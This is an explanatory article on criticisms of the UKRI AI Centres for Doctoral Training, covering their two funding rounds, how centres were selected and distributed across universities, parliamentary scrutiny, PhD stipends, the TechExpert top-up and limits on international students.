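# Criticisms of the UKRI AI Centres for Doctoral Training

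## What are the AI Centres for Doctoral Training, and how are they funded?

The UKRI AI Centres for Doctoral Training are groups of publicly funded PhD places in artificial intelligence at universities across the United Kingdom. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that distributes most of the government's research grants, has funded two rounds. The first paid for 16 centres, which took their first students in 2019, and cost £100 million. The second paid for 12 more, which opened in 2024, and cost £117 million. Each centre has a theme, such as music, healthcare or sustainable farming, and admits a cohort of students every year for five years. The students in a cohort take courses together and spend about four years on a doctorate.

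UKRI consists of seven research councils and two other funding bodies. One of the councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), is responsible for computing and engineering. It ran the two AI funding rounds that created UKRI's 28 AI centres, on behalf of the other councils. EPSRC also funds dozens of other doctoral centres, in fields from chemistry to fusion power. Much of the published criticism concerns those centres, or UKRI's PhD funding as a whole, rather than the AI centres specifically.

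### Why the government created them

In 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti reviewed the British AI industry for the government. Their proposals, set out in the UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017), included at least 200 additional PhD places dedicated to AI "at leading universities", with the number to rise every year.

In 2018, the UK government promised in its *AI Sector Deal*, an agreement with the industry, to build towards 200 extra AI studentships a year by 2020–21 and to have at least 1,000 government-supported PhD places at any one time by 2025. It put up £100 million and expected roughly £60 million from companies. Ministers reasoned that people who could develop AI were scarce and that other countries might lure them away. The increase was large for the field at the time, since the *AI Sector Deal* put AI enrolments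 at PhD level at just under 400 in 2015.

### From call to thesis

UKRI begins choosing centres by issuing a call, a public invitation to bid on themes it has set. In the second round, it offered up to £117 million for 10 to 15 centres and asked for bids that applied AI to at least one of seven areas: science and research, health, environment and energy, agriculture and food, defence and security, the creative industries, and responsible and trustworthy AI. It sent bids on the mathematical and computational foundations of AI, with no clear application, to a separate, concurrent EPSRC competition. One first-round centre, at University College London (UCL), had been devoted to that subject.

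Universities first submitted short outlines, due in February 2023. Each bid had one lead university, and others could join as partners. A university could lead at most two bids but could be a partner in any number. In April, a panel of academics, training managers and users of research met to judge each outline on its fit with the call, its plans for managing the centre and looking after students, and the training it would provide. UKRI then invited 32 bidders to submit full proposals. The rest received no feedback.

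Full proposals followed in July, each with a ten-page case and letters from outside partners on what they would contribute. One panel read and commented on the proposals in early September, and others interviewed the applicants later that month. They gave equal weight to five things: the students' training, the research environment, the value the centre would add, its research culture, and its management and use of resources. UKRI chose 12 of the 32 bids, based on the panels' ranking and the balance of subjects across the whole set.

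Two features of this process are relevant to later disputes. UKRI skipped postal peer review, in which specialists send in written assessments, so decisions relied entirely on the panels' judgement. It also let first-round centres bid again on the same terms as new applicants and chose not to give assessors its own information about those centres. Assessors could therefore consider an existing centre's record only as far as its applicants described it.

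Students apply to the university that holds the grant, not to UKRI, according to UKRI's *Update on collective talent funding*. In the second round, UKRI expected each centre to recruit at least ten students a year and at least 50 over five years, and to have a pool of 20 to 40 supervisors. Besides a research project, students take assessed courses, which must include responsible AI, and get some experience outside their own project, such as a company placement. The grant runs for eight and a half years, which allows for six months of preparation and five yearly intakes of students, each studying for four years.

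The public money pays for the staff who run the centre and for students' fees, research expenses such as travel, and stipends, which are tax-free payments for living costs. A centre may set its stipend above UKRI's minimum if it can justify doing so. The grant does not cover supervisors' time, buildings or overheads, which the university has to fund from other sources. UKRI money must meet at least half the cost of each student it supports, and a centre can support more students with the same grant by having a company or the university pay the rest.

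The rules on partner funding loosened between the two rounds. In 2018 every bid had to bring in a minimum amount of cash, according to UK Solar Physics' notice of the competition, *UKRI Centres for Doctoral Training to develop UK’s skills in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2023 UKRI set no minimum, reasoning that partners in some fields have less to give, although the Treasury still expected substantial outside contributions from the programme as a whole.

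### The two rounds compared

The first-round figures below come from UKRI's programme page. The second-round figures come from UKRI's announcement of the winners and a letter from Michelle Donelan (2024), then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Winners announced | February 2019 | October 2023 |
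| UKRI money | £100 million | £117 million |
| Centres | 16 | 12 |
| Universities, as UKRI counts them | 14 | 16 |
| Universities leading a centre | 14 | 11 |
| Planned students | about 1,000 | about 900 to 1,000 |
| From outside partners | £78 million | £71 million |
| From universities | £23 million | about £39 million (estimate) |

The number of universities leading a centre fell from 14 in the first round to 11 in the second. UKRI's own totals rise from 14 universities to 16, but they aren't comparable, because the first counts only lead universities and the second includes partners. The first total leaves out Cardiff University, for example, which announced its part in the centre led by Swansea in *Cardiff joins AI Doctoral Training Centre* (2019). Only Bristol, Edinburgh, Imperial and Southampton led centres in both rounds; UCL, which had led two, leads none in the second.

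Ministers gave two different sizes for the second round. Viscount Camrose (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer, referred to a further 1,000 PhDs. Four months later, Donelan told the Lords committee that the two rounds together would support up to 1,900 students, which leaves about 900 for the second. Depending on which figure is used, UKRI's funding per planned student rose from about £100,000 in the first round to between £117,000 and £130,000 in the second, before adjusting for inflation.

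The amount of partner funding is less clear. UKRI announced £110 million from "all partners" in October 2023, and Camrose's answer shows that this sum included universities. Donelan put the share from business, public bodies and charities at £71 million, including the money for more than 300 students. If universities supplied the remaining £39 million, they gave far more than in the first round, while outside partners gave slightly less. Not all of the partner funding is cash, because partners can also contribute the use of facilities or their experts' time, which may be valuable to a student but cannot pay a stipend.

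The first round met its numerical target. Times Higher Education's *UK names 14 AI doctoral training centres in £370 million PhD plan* (2019) put the first intake at 200 students, the yearly increase ministers had promised, and Camrose reported that the last cohort had started work by December 2023. The second round, at 180 to 200 places a year, is no bigger than the first, so by itself it does not provide the growth that Hall and Pesenti wanted.

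Ministers give a higher figure because they include five AI-themed centres that EPSRC funded separately in March 2024, with £37 million of public money and £31 million from partners. Donelan told the committee that the resulting 17 new centres would take at least 230 students a year. The five belong to an EPSRC programme of 65 centres, most of them in other subjects. UKRI's *£1 billion doctoral training investment announced* lists the 65 by theme but doesn't mark which five count as AI. The programme will train about 5% fewer students than EPSRC's 2018 round, even though total investment rose from £944 million to £1.09 billion, according to Chemistry World's *Doctoral training receives £1 billion but student numbers to fall by 5%*. That comparison covers EPSRC's centres in general, with no separate figure for AI.

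### The centres concerned with AI safety

Three of the 28 AI centres focus mainly on AI safety or accountability. King's College London and Imperial College London run the first-round centre in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence. The University of Bath leads another first-round centre, in accountable, responsible and transparent AI. The university planned for at least 60 students, drawn from engineering, social science and policy as well as AI (University of Bath, *Bath trains new generation of leaders in accountable, responsible and transparent AI*, 2019).

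The third, at York, belongs to the second round. Its subject is safety assurance, which means showing that a system is safe enough to use and stays safe as it changes. York's proposal gives the example of an AI service for cancer screening, which would have to adapt to new medical knowledge and regional differences in care without putting patients at risk. The university planned to train 60 researchers.

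King's also bid in 2023 for a successor to its centre and reached the last 32, but was not selected. York's is therefore the only one of the three with second-round funding. Some of the other new centres work on related problems. Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh train students in dependable robotics, and a second Edinburgh centre covers the responsible use of language technology.

### The other routes

Most UKRI-funded PhD students never join an AI centre. The main alternative is the flexible doctoral grant, long known as a Doctoral Training Partnership, which a university spends on PhD students in subjects it chooses. EPSRC supports about 1,000 studentships a year this way across all its subjects, including AI, according to Donelan. It allocates the money by formula, as UKRI's *Doctoral landscape award investments* explains, so universities do not have to design a themed centre and defend it before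 a panel. They can also move places between subjects as interest shifts, whereas a centre commits to a theme for five intakes. In its 2023 call, UKRI presented the two routes as complementary and expected flexible grants to keep meeting much of the demand for doctoral students.

In January 2024 UKRI replaced nine doctoral schemes with two types of award. The "doctoral landscape award" replaced the flexible grant, and the "doctoral focal award" replaced the centre for doctoral training. UKRI's *Doctoral training investment framework* says focal awards suit areas that need many students in one place and a highly tailored programme. The AI centres kept their existing terms and can keep their branding, though UKRI's *Doctoral focal award investments* now lists them as focal awards.

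Funding may also change along with the names. YCEDE, a Yorkshire consortium that works on equity in doctoral education, expected funding for focal awards to rise from 2024 and funding for landscape awards to fall, but UKRI said that the new framework did not determine how much each council would spend. Some newer awards of both types also cover AI. UKRI has announced more than £40 million for over 320 studentships in AI, bioscience and related fields, starting in 2026. These awards are not AI centres, and UKRI has not announced a third round of centres. When UKRI launched its first AI strategy in February 2026, with £1.6 billion over four years, it promised more doctoral places designed with businesses but did not say that they would be in centres.

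Critics of themed funding often prefer responsive mode, which funds proposals on subjects that researchers choose themselves. It pays mainly for research projects, not organised doctoral training. UKRI now budgets for the two separately, so money saved on doctoral centres would not automatically go to responsive mode. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* reported £3.653 billion for curiosity-driven research in 2026–27, with PhD funding counted separately.

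### The criticisms

Academics and members of the House of Lords have questioned how UKRI distributes doctoral funding, some because it reaches too few universities and others because UKRI spreads it too thinly. They have also raised concerns about low stipends and limits on recruiting students from abroad. Academics who favour flexible grants or responsive mode doubt that centres train people any better. Another concern is how many graduates stay in British research. *Developing AI skills in the UKRI-supported community* (Stanfield, Nelles and Vorley, 2026) points to fragmented training, difficulty keeping digital talent in academia and limited diversity, but it covers UKRI's whole research community, not just the AI centres.

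## Does the money go to too few universities, or is it spread too thinly?

Academics accused the research councils of favouring large universities long before the AI centres existed. In January 2011 the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds social science, announced that it would pay for PhD students at only 45 universities, grouped into 21 consortia. All 45 were universities before 1992, when the former polytechnics began to gain that title. Jump (2011) reported in *Research intelligence* that the ESRC's own review panels had recommended spreading the funding more widely, across about 25 training centres with guaranteed places and 19 smaller units whose students would compete for funding. More than half of the smaller units would have been at the newer universities.

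The ESRC then learned that its budget would fall by 12% in real terms. It cut its studentships from 750 to 600 and dropped all of the smaller units and some of the centres. Its chief executive, Paul Boyle, said the centres had submitted much better bids, but admitted that the government's enthusiasm for concentrating research had influenced the decision. He also argued that students in sizeable groups learn from one another and across disciplines, which is still the usual argument for doctoral centres.

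Critics replied that good social science was widespread. Libby Aston, director of the University Alliance, pointed out that its members held nearly 100 active ESRC grants, but none of their proposed units would get PhD funding. Boyle suggested that centres could form partnerships with strong groups elsewhere. Robert Dingwall of Nottingham Trent University doubted that they would, since partnerships meant "exporting cash". Others worried that in the next competition, due in 2015, newcomers would face rivals who had built up their training with five years of ESRC money.

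EPSRC, which later ran the AI rounds, had already set up a network of centres in 2009 and planned to confine all its future studentships to the 24 institutions involved. Jump counted only one of these as a newer university.

### Which universities run the AI centres

The critics of 2011 were talking about social science, so their complaint needs testing against the AI centres. The count below uses the lists of centres in UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* and its announcement of the second round. The Russell Group is an association of 24 large, research-intensive universities.

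| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Centres with a Russell Group lead | 14 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| Lead universities in the Russell Group | 12 of 14 | 7 of 11 |
| Lead universities that gained the title in 1992 or later | 0 | 2 |
| **Centres by region of lead university** | | |
| London | 5 | 1 |
| South East | 1 | 3 |
| South West | 3 | 1 |
| East of England | 1 | 0 |
| Midlands | 0 | 1 |
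| Northern England | 2 | 3 |
| Scotland | 3 | 3 |
| Wales | 1 | 0 |
| Northern Ireland | 0 | 0 |

The old complaint fits the first round well, since the only lead universities outside the Russell Group were Bath and Swansea, both pre-1992. It fits the second round less well, because Heriot-Watt, Lincoln, Northumbria and Surrey all lead centres, and Lincoln and Northumbria are newer universities. Aberdeen, Strathclyde and Royal Holloway joined as partners, as did two Russell Group members, Cambridge and Queen's University Belfast. Counting partners, nine of the 16 universities in the second round belong to the Russell Group. UKRI's programme page lists only the lead universities for the first round, so there is no equivalent figure.

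Eight centres out of 12 is still a large share for a group that contains fewer than one in five British universities. But these universities do much of the country's AI research, so a fair competition might produce a similar result. Of the 32 bids that reached the final stage, at least four came from newer universities (Huddersfield, Lincoln, Northumbria and Nottingham Trent). Two of those four won, compared with 12 of the 32 overall. The numbers are tiny, but they give no sign that the final panels marked newer universities down. Bias could still have affected the earlier stage, but UKRI's list of finalists can't show this because it leaves out the rejected outlines.

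Existing centres also did not squeeze out newcomers, which the ESRC's critics had feared would happen. Ten of the 14 universities that led centres in the first round lead none in the second, although one of them, Cambridge, remains as a partner. At least seven of the ten had a bid among the last 32: Exeter, Glasgow, King's, Leeds, Queen Mary, Swansea and UCL. UKRI chose not to give assessors its own information about existing centres. This may have reduced the advantage of having run one, but no published evidence shows that it did.

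Wales lost most, as no Welsh university has any part in the second round. Swansea, with Aberystwyth, Bangor, Bristol and Cardiff, proposed a successor to its first-round centre that would have trained at least 55 students, but the bid failed. London went from five centres to one, at Imperial. No West Midlands university has led a centre in either round, although Warwick reached the final stage in 2023 with a bid on offshore energy.

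### UCL's complaint and the House of Lords

David Barber of UCL, one of the London universities that lost out, made the opposite complaint, that UKRI had underfunded the strongest departments. Barber directs UCL's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and led its first-round doctoral centre in foundational AI. In 2023 he sent written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for its inquiry into large language models, and the committee quoted him in its *1st Report*, published on 2 February 2024. He called the situation "alarming" and said that successful centres with a record of producing commercial spin-outs (companies set up to sell academic research) were at significant risk.

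His evidence probably came before the second-round results. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, the committee took submissions between July and September 2023, and UKRI announced the winners at the end of October. But UKRI had published the 32 finalists in May, and no bid led by Barber was among them. UCL had a finalist in another field, data-intensive physics, but it lost. A bid called "AI enabled healthcare", almost the name of UCL's other first-round centre, also lost.

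The rules of the call may explain why Barber's centre has no successor better than any judgement of its quality does. The second round excluded bids purely on the foundations of AI, so the centre could not have continued in its old form.

Barber also had an interest in the outcome, as head of a centre whose funding was ending and as an entrepreneur. He co-founded re:infer, Humanloop and Vectify, according to Gen AI Hub's *Why academic AI research is essential*. He knows spin-outs at first hand and may be right about them, but a claim about the country's leading AI departments needs support from more than one of them.

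On a visit to UCL Business, the university's commercial arm, the committee heard that changes in how UKRI allocated money for doctoral centres had caused a significant drop in funded AI PhD places. Both pieces of testimony therefore came from UCL, and the committee did not quantify the drop. It warned that many universities would probably turn to overseas funding, with China a likely source, but gave no example of an AI centre or department that had replaced lost UKRI places with foreign money. It also cited the Intelligence and Security Committee's concern about funders who demand intellectual property in return. Its cautious recommendation was that the government review UKRI's allocations for AI PhDs in light of these concerns.

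Donelan, the science secretary at the time, appeared before the committee four days later. Lord Hall of Birkenhead told her that the evidence from UCL had surprised him. He had expected requests for a bit more money here and there, but instead heard about an alarming fall in AI-related PhDs. Donelan answered that UKRI had changed its approach but that "the actual number of PhD students will be maintained".

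Lord Hall asked again, wondering whether UKRI was "spreading it thin" or whether applicants were adding AI to their proposals because it had become fashionable. Donelan repeated that the total would hold and offered to have UKRI write with details, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). She did not say whether she meant students in the AI centres, in all doctoral centres or in AI generally. His question was also about who received the places, which a national total would not show.

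Donelan herself gave the details in a letter on 17 April. She set out the sums invested and the expected number of students, included the five AI-themed centres that EPSRC had just funded separately, and defended the selection of all 17 new centres as competitive and independently reviewed. Over 450 organisations had signed up as partners. She did not explain why some established centres had lost their funding.

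Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, wrote in her reply of 2 May, listed on UK Parliament's *Large language models* page, that Donelan's figures did not sufficiently address the committee's questions. She accepted that recruitment was rising in some areas. But the committee had asked whether UKRI's way of allocating money left a gap at "a small number of high-end institutions", and whether foreign actors might gain influence over sensitive research as a result. The Deputy Prime Minister had recently given a speech about universities' dependence on foreign funding, and Stowell asked whether the government's review of academic security had considered UKRI's allocations.

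In her last answer, sent on 16 May, Donelan (2024) wrote that UKRI awarded money through open competitions with equal opportunities for every applicant, and that good proposals often far outnumbered those it could fund. Her sentence denying a funding gap is missing at least one word between "While we do not observe a systemic" and "our approach does not create a funding gap". She described the government's security advice for universities and confirmed that the review was under way, but did not say whether the review covered UKRI's allocations.

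Donelan's defence is valid but incomplete. UCL had the same right to bid as anyone else, but an open competition can still leave a strong department without money, especially when the funder chooses the themes. She also provided no figures for the leading departments before or after the second round. The committee never named the institutions it had in mind, apart from UCL.

### Did UKRI spread the money thinly?

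Measured by grant size, UKRI spread its money less thinly in the second round, when the average per centre rose from £6.25 million to £9.75 million, before adjusting for inflation. The list of winners also doesn't suggest that UKRI neglected leading departments as a group. Edinburgh kept two centres, Imperial kept one, and Oxford, which had led none in the first round, gained one.

UKRI did spread the second round more widely in other ways, giving a larger share of centres to universities outside the Russell Group and asking for applied work across seven areas, from farming to defence. Someone who thinks progress in AI depends mainly on a few groups working on its foundations could reasonably object. But that objection is about priorities, and UCL's evidence to the committee does not establish that the new centres are weaker than the ones they replaced.

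The Arts and Humanities Research Council, which is also part of UKRI, spread PhD funding evenly by choosing 50 universities and giving each three studentships a year, regardless of size. In Times Higher Education's *Will funding cuts devalue arts and humanities PhDs in the UK?*, one London professor called this "crazy" for UCL, which has about 6,000 research students. Universities have always had to compete for the AI centres, however, and most get nothing.

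### How many places does public money pay for?

In February, Donelan promised outright that student numbers would hold. The *Government response to the Committee's report* (2024), dated 17 April, was much less confident. In it, ministers conceded that the number of students "which public funds will cover through this route will decrease", because of inflation and higher stipends. They hoped that companies would sponsor enough extra students to keep the total steady. Donelan's letter about PhD funding, dated the same day, mentioned neither the fall nor the hope.

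Her total of 1,900 students leaves roughly 900 for the second round. Partners fund 300 or more of these, so as a rough estimate UKRI would be paying for fewer than 600. Using Viscount Camrose's figure of 1,000 for the second round would raise that to just under 700.

No minister has published either number, and the calculation depends on two assumptions: that the 1,900 includes the students whom partners fund, and that partners pay the full cost of those students. UKRI's rules let it share the cost of a place with a company or university, so if many of the 300 are on shared funding, UKRI is contributing to more than 600 students. The estimate of 600 is still plausible, because UKRI's minimum of 50 students for each centre comes to exactly that total.

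The government has admitted that publicly funded places would decrease, but the published figures do not show by how much. The first round's total of 1,000 students includes places that partners paid for, and UKRI does not separate them in its published totals, so comparing that total with the 600 publicly funded places would overstate the cut, at 40%. If partners funded a third of the students then, as they seem to now, public money paid for about 670, and the fall to 600 would be about a tenth. If partners funded a smaller share in the first round, the fall was larger.

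The total number of students, whoever pays for them, has held up better, so Donelan was roughly right about UKRI's own AI centres, provided the partners contribute what they promised.

A broader count gives her less support. Ministers expected all 17 new centres to take 230 new students a year between them, or about 1,150 over five intakes. In the same government response, they referred to 24 AI centres that would train more than 1,500 students, without identifying them, and then described the 12 new ones separately. They had most likely added eight AI-themed EPSRC centres from 2018 to the 16 in UKRI's first round. If so, the proper comparison is between 24 old centres and 17 new ones, and the total number of students fell by about a quarter. That would match what the committee heard at UCL Business, but it depends on a guess about which centres ministers were counting.

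EPSRC's wider programme of centres was also shrinking slightly. Lord Vallance, science minister in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, acknowledged in the Lords that UKRI's overall PhD funding had decreased from 2018 to 2022. He said the number of PhD students had not fallen, because their sources of funding had become more varied. His remarks, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), covered every subject and a period before the second AI round, so they cannot settle the dispute about the AI centres.

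### The 2026 AI labs

In June 2026 UKRI announced two new laboratories for fundamental AI research, one led by UCL, with Barber in charge, and the other by Oxford. They will share up to £60 million from EPSRC over six years, according to the UK Government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*. UKRI had originally planned a single lab with £40 million. Each lab gets about £8 million to start with, and the rest depends on an assessment in autumn 2026.

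Barber's lab, SOFAIR, is to design new kinds of open-source AI that run on widely available hardware, with Cambridge, Edinburgh and Oxford as partners. Oxford's lab, BOLD, will look for new ways for AI to learn, with Imperial and UCL as partners. All five universities belong to the Russell Group. As research funding, the award largely addresses the complaint that UKRI was neglecting the strongest departments, and it supports the foundational work that UKRI had excluded from the second round of AI centres.

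It does much less for doctoral places. UKRI set aside £2 million in each lab for at least ten PhD students, so the two labs together guarantee only 20 places, whereas a single second-round AI centre is expected to train at least 50 students. The labs are not AI centres, so their students will not count towards the places in either round. The funding is up to £200,000 a student, compared with £117,000 to £130,000 of UKRI money per planned student in the second round.

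## Can the centres attract students, and who is shut out?

The first round of AI centres admitted all five of its planned cohorts, so the centres have managed to recruit students. Critics of UKRI's PhD funding worry more about who applies. They argue that the stipend is too low to compete with industry pay and that it deters people without savings or family money. Nearly all of this criticism is about PhD funding in all subjects, but it may apply more strongly to AI, where graduates can find well-paid work without a doctorate.

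### What the stipend is worth

The figures below come from UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders* and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Academic year | Rise on previous year | Minimum stipend |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 1.6% | £15,009 |
| 2020–21 | 1.8% | £15,285 |
| 2021–22 | 2.1% | £15,609 |
| 2022–23 | 13.2% | £17,668 |
| 2023–24 | 5.4% | £18,622 |
| 2024–25 | 3.3% | £19,237 |
| 2025–26 | 8.0% | £20,780 |
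| 2026–27 | 4.9% | £21,805 |

Students in London get at least £23,805 in 2026–27, according to Rowsell (2026), in *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students*.

UKRI described the 8% stipend rise of October 2025 as the largest in real terms since 2003. It wanted the stipend to at least match the take-home pay of a worker on the national living wage, the legal minimum for most adults. Campaigners welcomed the rise but wanted more. Ansh Bhatnagar, a physics student who co-founded the group PGRs Against Low Pay, told Chemistry World that the new stipend would still be worth almost £1,000 less than 22 years earlier. His claim and UKRI's can both be true, since a large rise can still fail to make up for earlier losses. The University and College Union asked UKRI to adopt the Real Living Wage, a higher voluntary rate (*Big pay win for PGRs on UKRI stipends*, 2025).

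In 2002 a review led by Gareth Roberts recommended that the average stipend match what a typical new graduate earns after tax. The minimum stipend was worth 86% of the average graduate starting salary in 2018–19, the last year with comparable figures, according to SQW's *Understanding the effect of UKRI stipend levels on UKRI studentships* (2025), which UKRI commissioned. That average covers graduates in general. Starting salaries in AI and software are probably higher, which would make the gap wider for the AI centres.

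Students pay no tax on a stipend, so it is worth more than a salary of the same size. With income tax at 20% and National Insurance at 8% on earnings above £12,570, an employee needs a salary of about £25,400 to take home £21,805, and about £28,200 to match the London minimum. These sums leave out student loan repayments, which would reduce the employee's take-home pay, and employers' pension contributions, which students do not get.

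Many students in computing and engineering receive more than the minimum. SQW found that 35% of EPSRC-funded students did in 2023–24, compared with 21% across all the research councils. It gave no separate figure for the AI centres.

The same study offers some evidence that low pay puts people off. Chemistry World reported that almost 40% of the academics and managers who ran training grants knew of someone who had turned down a doctorate because of the stipend. About half thought that students on the minimum could not cover their living costs without a job or help from family. But universities told SQW that other factors might matter more to potential applicants, and that students short of money usually took longer to finish rather than dropping out. SQW surveyed universities and grant holders, not students or the graduates who chose industry, so the evidence is second-hand and comes from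 people who would benefit from more generous funding.

Higher stipends also mean fewer publicly funded places, as ministers conceded in 2024. One comment recorded at UKRI's July 2022 meeting with the first-round AI centres was that expecting universities to make up the difference was "false optimism". The minimum stipend rose by 13% that autumn. When UKRI announced the 2025 increase, it said it did not plan to cut recruitment in the coming year.

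### The TechExpert pilot

In 2025 the government announced TechExpert, a £48.4 million scheme to pay 500 home students up to £10,000 a year on top of the minimum stipend. DSIT, the science ministry, funds the scheme, and EPSRC runs it with two other councils. The first students started in 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *TechExpert* page advertised £31,000 a year for all four years at a defence and security centre there, which is not one of UKRI's AI centres. An employee would need a salary of about £38,200 to take home as much. In return for the extra money, students spend up to ten days a year on other activities, such as encouraging young people to consider careers in technology.

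Nine of the 12 second-round AI centres take part, judging by the list in the government's *TechExpert* guidance. They are led by Bristol, Edinburgh, Imperial, Lincoln, Manchester, Northumbria, Oxford, Surrey and York. Edinburgh leads two AI centres, but only its centre for responsible language technology is listed. Heriot-Watt's and Southampton's are also missing. The list has 39 centres and focal awards, many in quantum technology, semiconductors or engineering biology. If the 500 places were spread evenly across the list, the nine AI centres would get about 115.

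According to Intelligent Earth, Oxford's AI centre for environmental research, the pilot is meant to test whether a higher stipend can make a PhD a realistic alternative to an entry-level job in industry, and to give people already in work a way back into research. But the government chose centres for their relevance to its industrial strategy, not at random, which will make the results hard to interpret. If York attracts more home applicants than Southampton, the reason could be the stipend or the subject. Comparing each centre's home applications before and after the top-up would help, although the minimum stipend rose at the same time.

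The government expanded the scheme before the first students had started. In July 2026 it changed the name to TechFirst PhD Support and doubled the target to 1,000 home students over two intakes, according to GovDiff's *TechExpert* page, which tracks changes to government guidance. The new guidance explicitly excludes international students. The original budget could cover the larger number, since 1,000 top-ups of £10,000 a year for four years would cost £40 million. Ministers may have seen encouraging application figures by July, but they could not yet know whether better-paid students would stay on their courses or finish sooner.

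Excluding international students from the higher stipend means that students in the same cohort are paid differently for the same training. For 2027 entry, Bristol's AI centre offers home students £30,000. The few international students it can fund will get the standard stipend plus £3,385, or £25,190 at the 2026–27 rate, according to the University of Bristol's *Funding* page. The University of Edinburgh acknowledged that this was difficult for international students, who already face higher costs, but said its centre had no money to raise their stipends.

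In September 2025 ministers were asked in Parliament what they had done to assess the effect of the restriction on Britain's competitiveness in AI. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, replied that the government was attracting foreign talent through two other schemes, the AI Global Fellowships and the Spärck AI scholarships. He called this a balance between supporting domestic students and bringing in people from abroad. He did not mention any assessment, and the other schemes do not show whether AI centres will lose good foreign applicants.

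### Are fewer home students doing PhDs?

The best argument for favouring home students came from Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and Oxford engineer. In June 2025 he told the Lords that the share of UK-domiciled computer science graduates going on to doctorates had fallen by 39% in four years. When he cited the same figure in October 2024, he attributed it to the Graduate Outcomes survey, which asks people what they are doing 15 months after graduating. The four years were 2019 to 2022, according to Parallel Parliament's *Computer Science Applications to English Universities* (2024).

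The 39% fall is in the share of UK graduates going on to doctorates. The number of home PhD students may have fallen much less, because computer science has been growing. In the October debate Baroness Barran said that student numbers in the subject had risen by 55% in five years. If the number of UK graduates had grown that much while the share fell by 39%, the number starting doctorates would have dropped by only about 5%. The true fall was probably larger, since her figure covers a different period and counts all students, including those from abroad.

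Lord Vallance, the science minister, agreed in June 2025 that the government needed to "look at and understand" the move away from doctorates. He pointed to planned AI fellowships and scholarships, and said that part of the change came from how EU students are classified, according to Parallel Parliament. Classification is a weak explanation for a fall among graduates who lived in the UK before university. Tarassenko had suggested charging no interest on undergraduate loans while graduates study for a PhD, but Vallance did not respond to this.

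There is similar evidence from other subjects. Chemistry World reported in 2025 that the number of UK students starting PhDs had fallen by almost 30% since 2018–19. However, temporary government funding had inflated the earlier numbers, and fewer funded places would mean fewer starters even if just as many people wanted to apply. As Rowsell noted, the government accepted in its 2025 skills White Paper that the proportion of home PhD students was declining, and promised to investigate.

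None of these figures covers the AI centres, which kept recruiting throughout the period Tarassenko was talking about. UKRI could find out whether the centres attract fewer home applicants than before, but it does not appear to have published the answer.

### Limits on students from abroad

UKRI lets each centre award up to 30% of its new studentships in any year to people who do not meet its UK residence rules. The overseas share of all UK PhD students is higher than that cap. A peer told the Lords in November 2024 that 46,300 of the country's 113,000 PhD students, or 41%, were from overseas (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

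The rules on fees became less favourable to international students while universities were bidding for the second round. In guidance first issued in November 2022, UKRI told universities not to charge international students on its grants more than the fee it paid for home students. By May 2023 universities could charge the full international fee, but UKRI would still pay only the home rate. Unless the university waives the difference or finds a partner to cover it, the student has to pay, so someone without money may be unable to accept a funded place.

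It is also unclear how far partner funding can get around the cap. The November guidance exempted students funded by companies or universities from the residence test. But in May, UKRI told a bidder that the 30% maximum applied regardless of how students were funded. Foreign students who fund themselves can join a centre's activities but do not count towards its official student numbers.

The cap protects places for home students at a time when ministers are worried about losing them. The case against it is that AI employers depend on foreign recruits. Of the businesses surveyed for DSIT, 38% had hired from outside the UK, according to Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025 report* (2026). It is not known whether the cap makes the AI centres turn away stronger candidates. In its monitoring survey for 2024–25, UKRI asked the second-round centres how they had applied the cap, what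 problems it had caused and which subjects drew mainly international applicants. The replies were due by January 2026, but UKRI does not seem to have released them.

### Gender, ethnicity and class

There are also no published figures on the diversity of the AI centres' own students. Each second-round centre has to report its numbers of applicants, interviews, offers and acceptances to UKRI, broken down by sex, age, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation. These counts could show, for instance, whether women apply less often or apply and get rejected. The monitoring return does not cover social class.

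The available substitute figures cover much wider groups. Women held 20% of AI jobs in 2025, four percentage points fewer than in 2020, according to Gardiner & Theobald, but that figure covers workers rather than PhD students. EPSRC's *Detailed ethnicity analysis* covers its PhD students in every subject. Of those who disclosed their ethnicity in 2021–22, 17% belonged to a minority ethnic group. EPSRC does not know the ethnicity of about 36% of its students, so the true share could be quite different.

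In the 2023 call, UKRI told centres to act as "a beacon for equality, diversity, and inclusion". It encouraged bidders to explain how they would recruit fairly, reduce unconscious bias, support people with caring responsibilities and measure their progress. Assessors considered these plans at the full proposal stage. UKRI intended to check on them in a mid-term review, which would include students' views.

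UKRI did not set targets, however. When a bidder asked in January 2023 what gender balance it expected among managers and supervisors, UKRI replied that it had no specific expectation, because the right balance might differ between research areas. That is reasonable, since a target suitable for healthcare might be out of reach in robotics, but UKRI could have asked each centre to do better than the average for its field. It did use a number for its own assessment panels, aiming for at least 30% from the underrepresented gender, according to its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2022).

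That assessment, which UKRI completed before the call, deals mostly with grant applicants and the people who judge their applications. It covers accessible venues, religious holidays and bias training for panel members. UKRI cited no data on students, although the first-round centres had admitted four cohorts by then and could have supplied some.

The complaint about stipends matters most for class, the area with the least evidence to test it. Universities and grant holders told SQW that the minimum stipend put people from poorer backgrounds at a disadvantage, along with parents and carers. Times Higher Education's *Increase London PhD allowance by £2,500, UKRI urged* reports that the government conceded in its White Paper that financial barriers to a PhD were "still too high" for people from lower socio-economic backgrounds. London students' unions wanted the £2,500 increase to stop doctoral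 study in the capital becoming a preserve of the privileged. Only one second-round AI centre, Imperial's, is led by a London university, so the demand affects few of the programme's current places. TechExpert may help poorer home students in the nine participating centres, but nobody will be able to tell without data on class.

### Disability and part-time study

UKRI improved the terms for disabled and ill students across all its doctoral grants in October 2025. Students can now take up to 28 weeks of medical leave and get extensions more easily. UKRI also said it had removed barriers that might stop disabled students from getting support.

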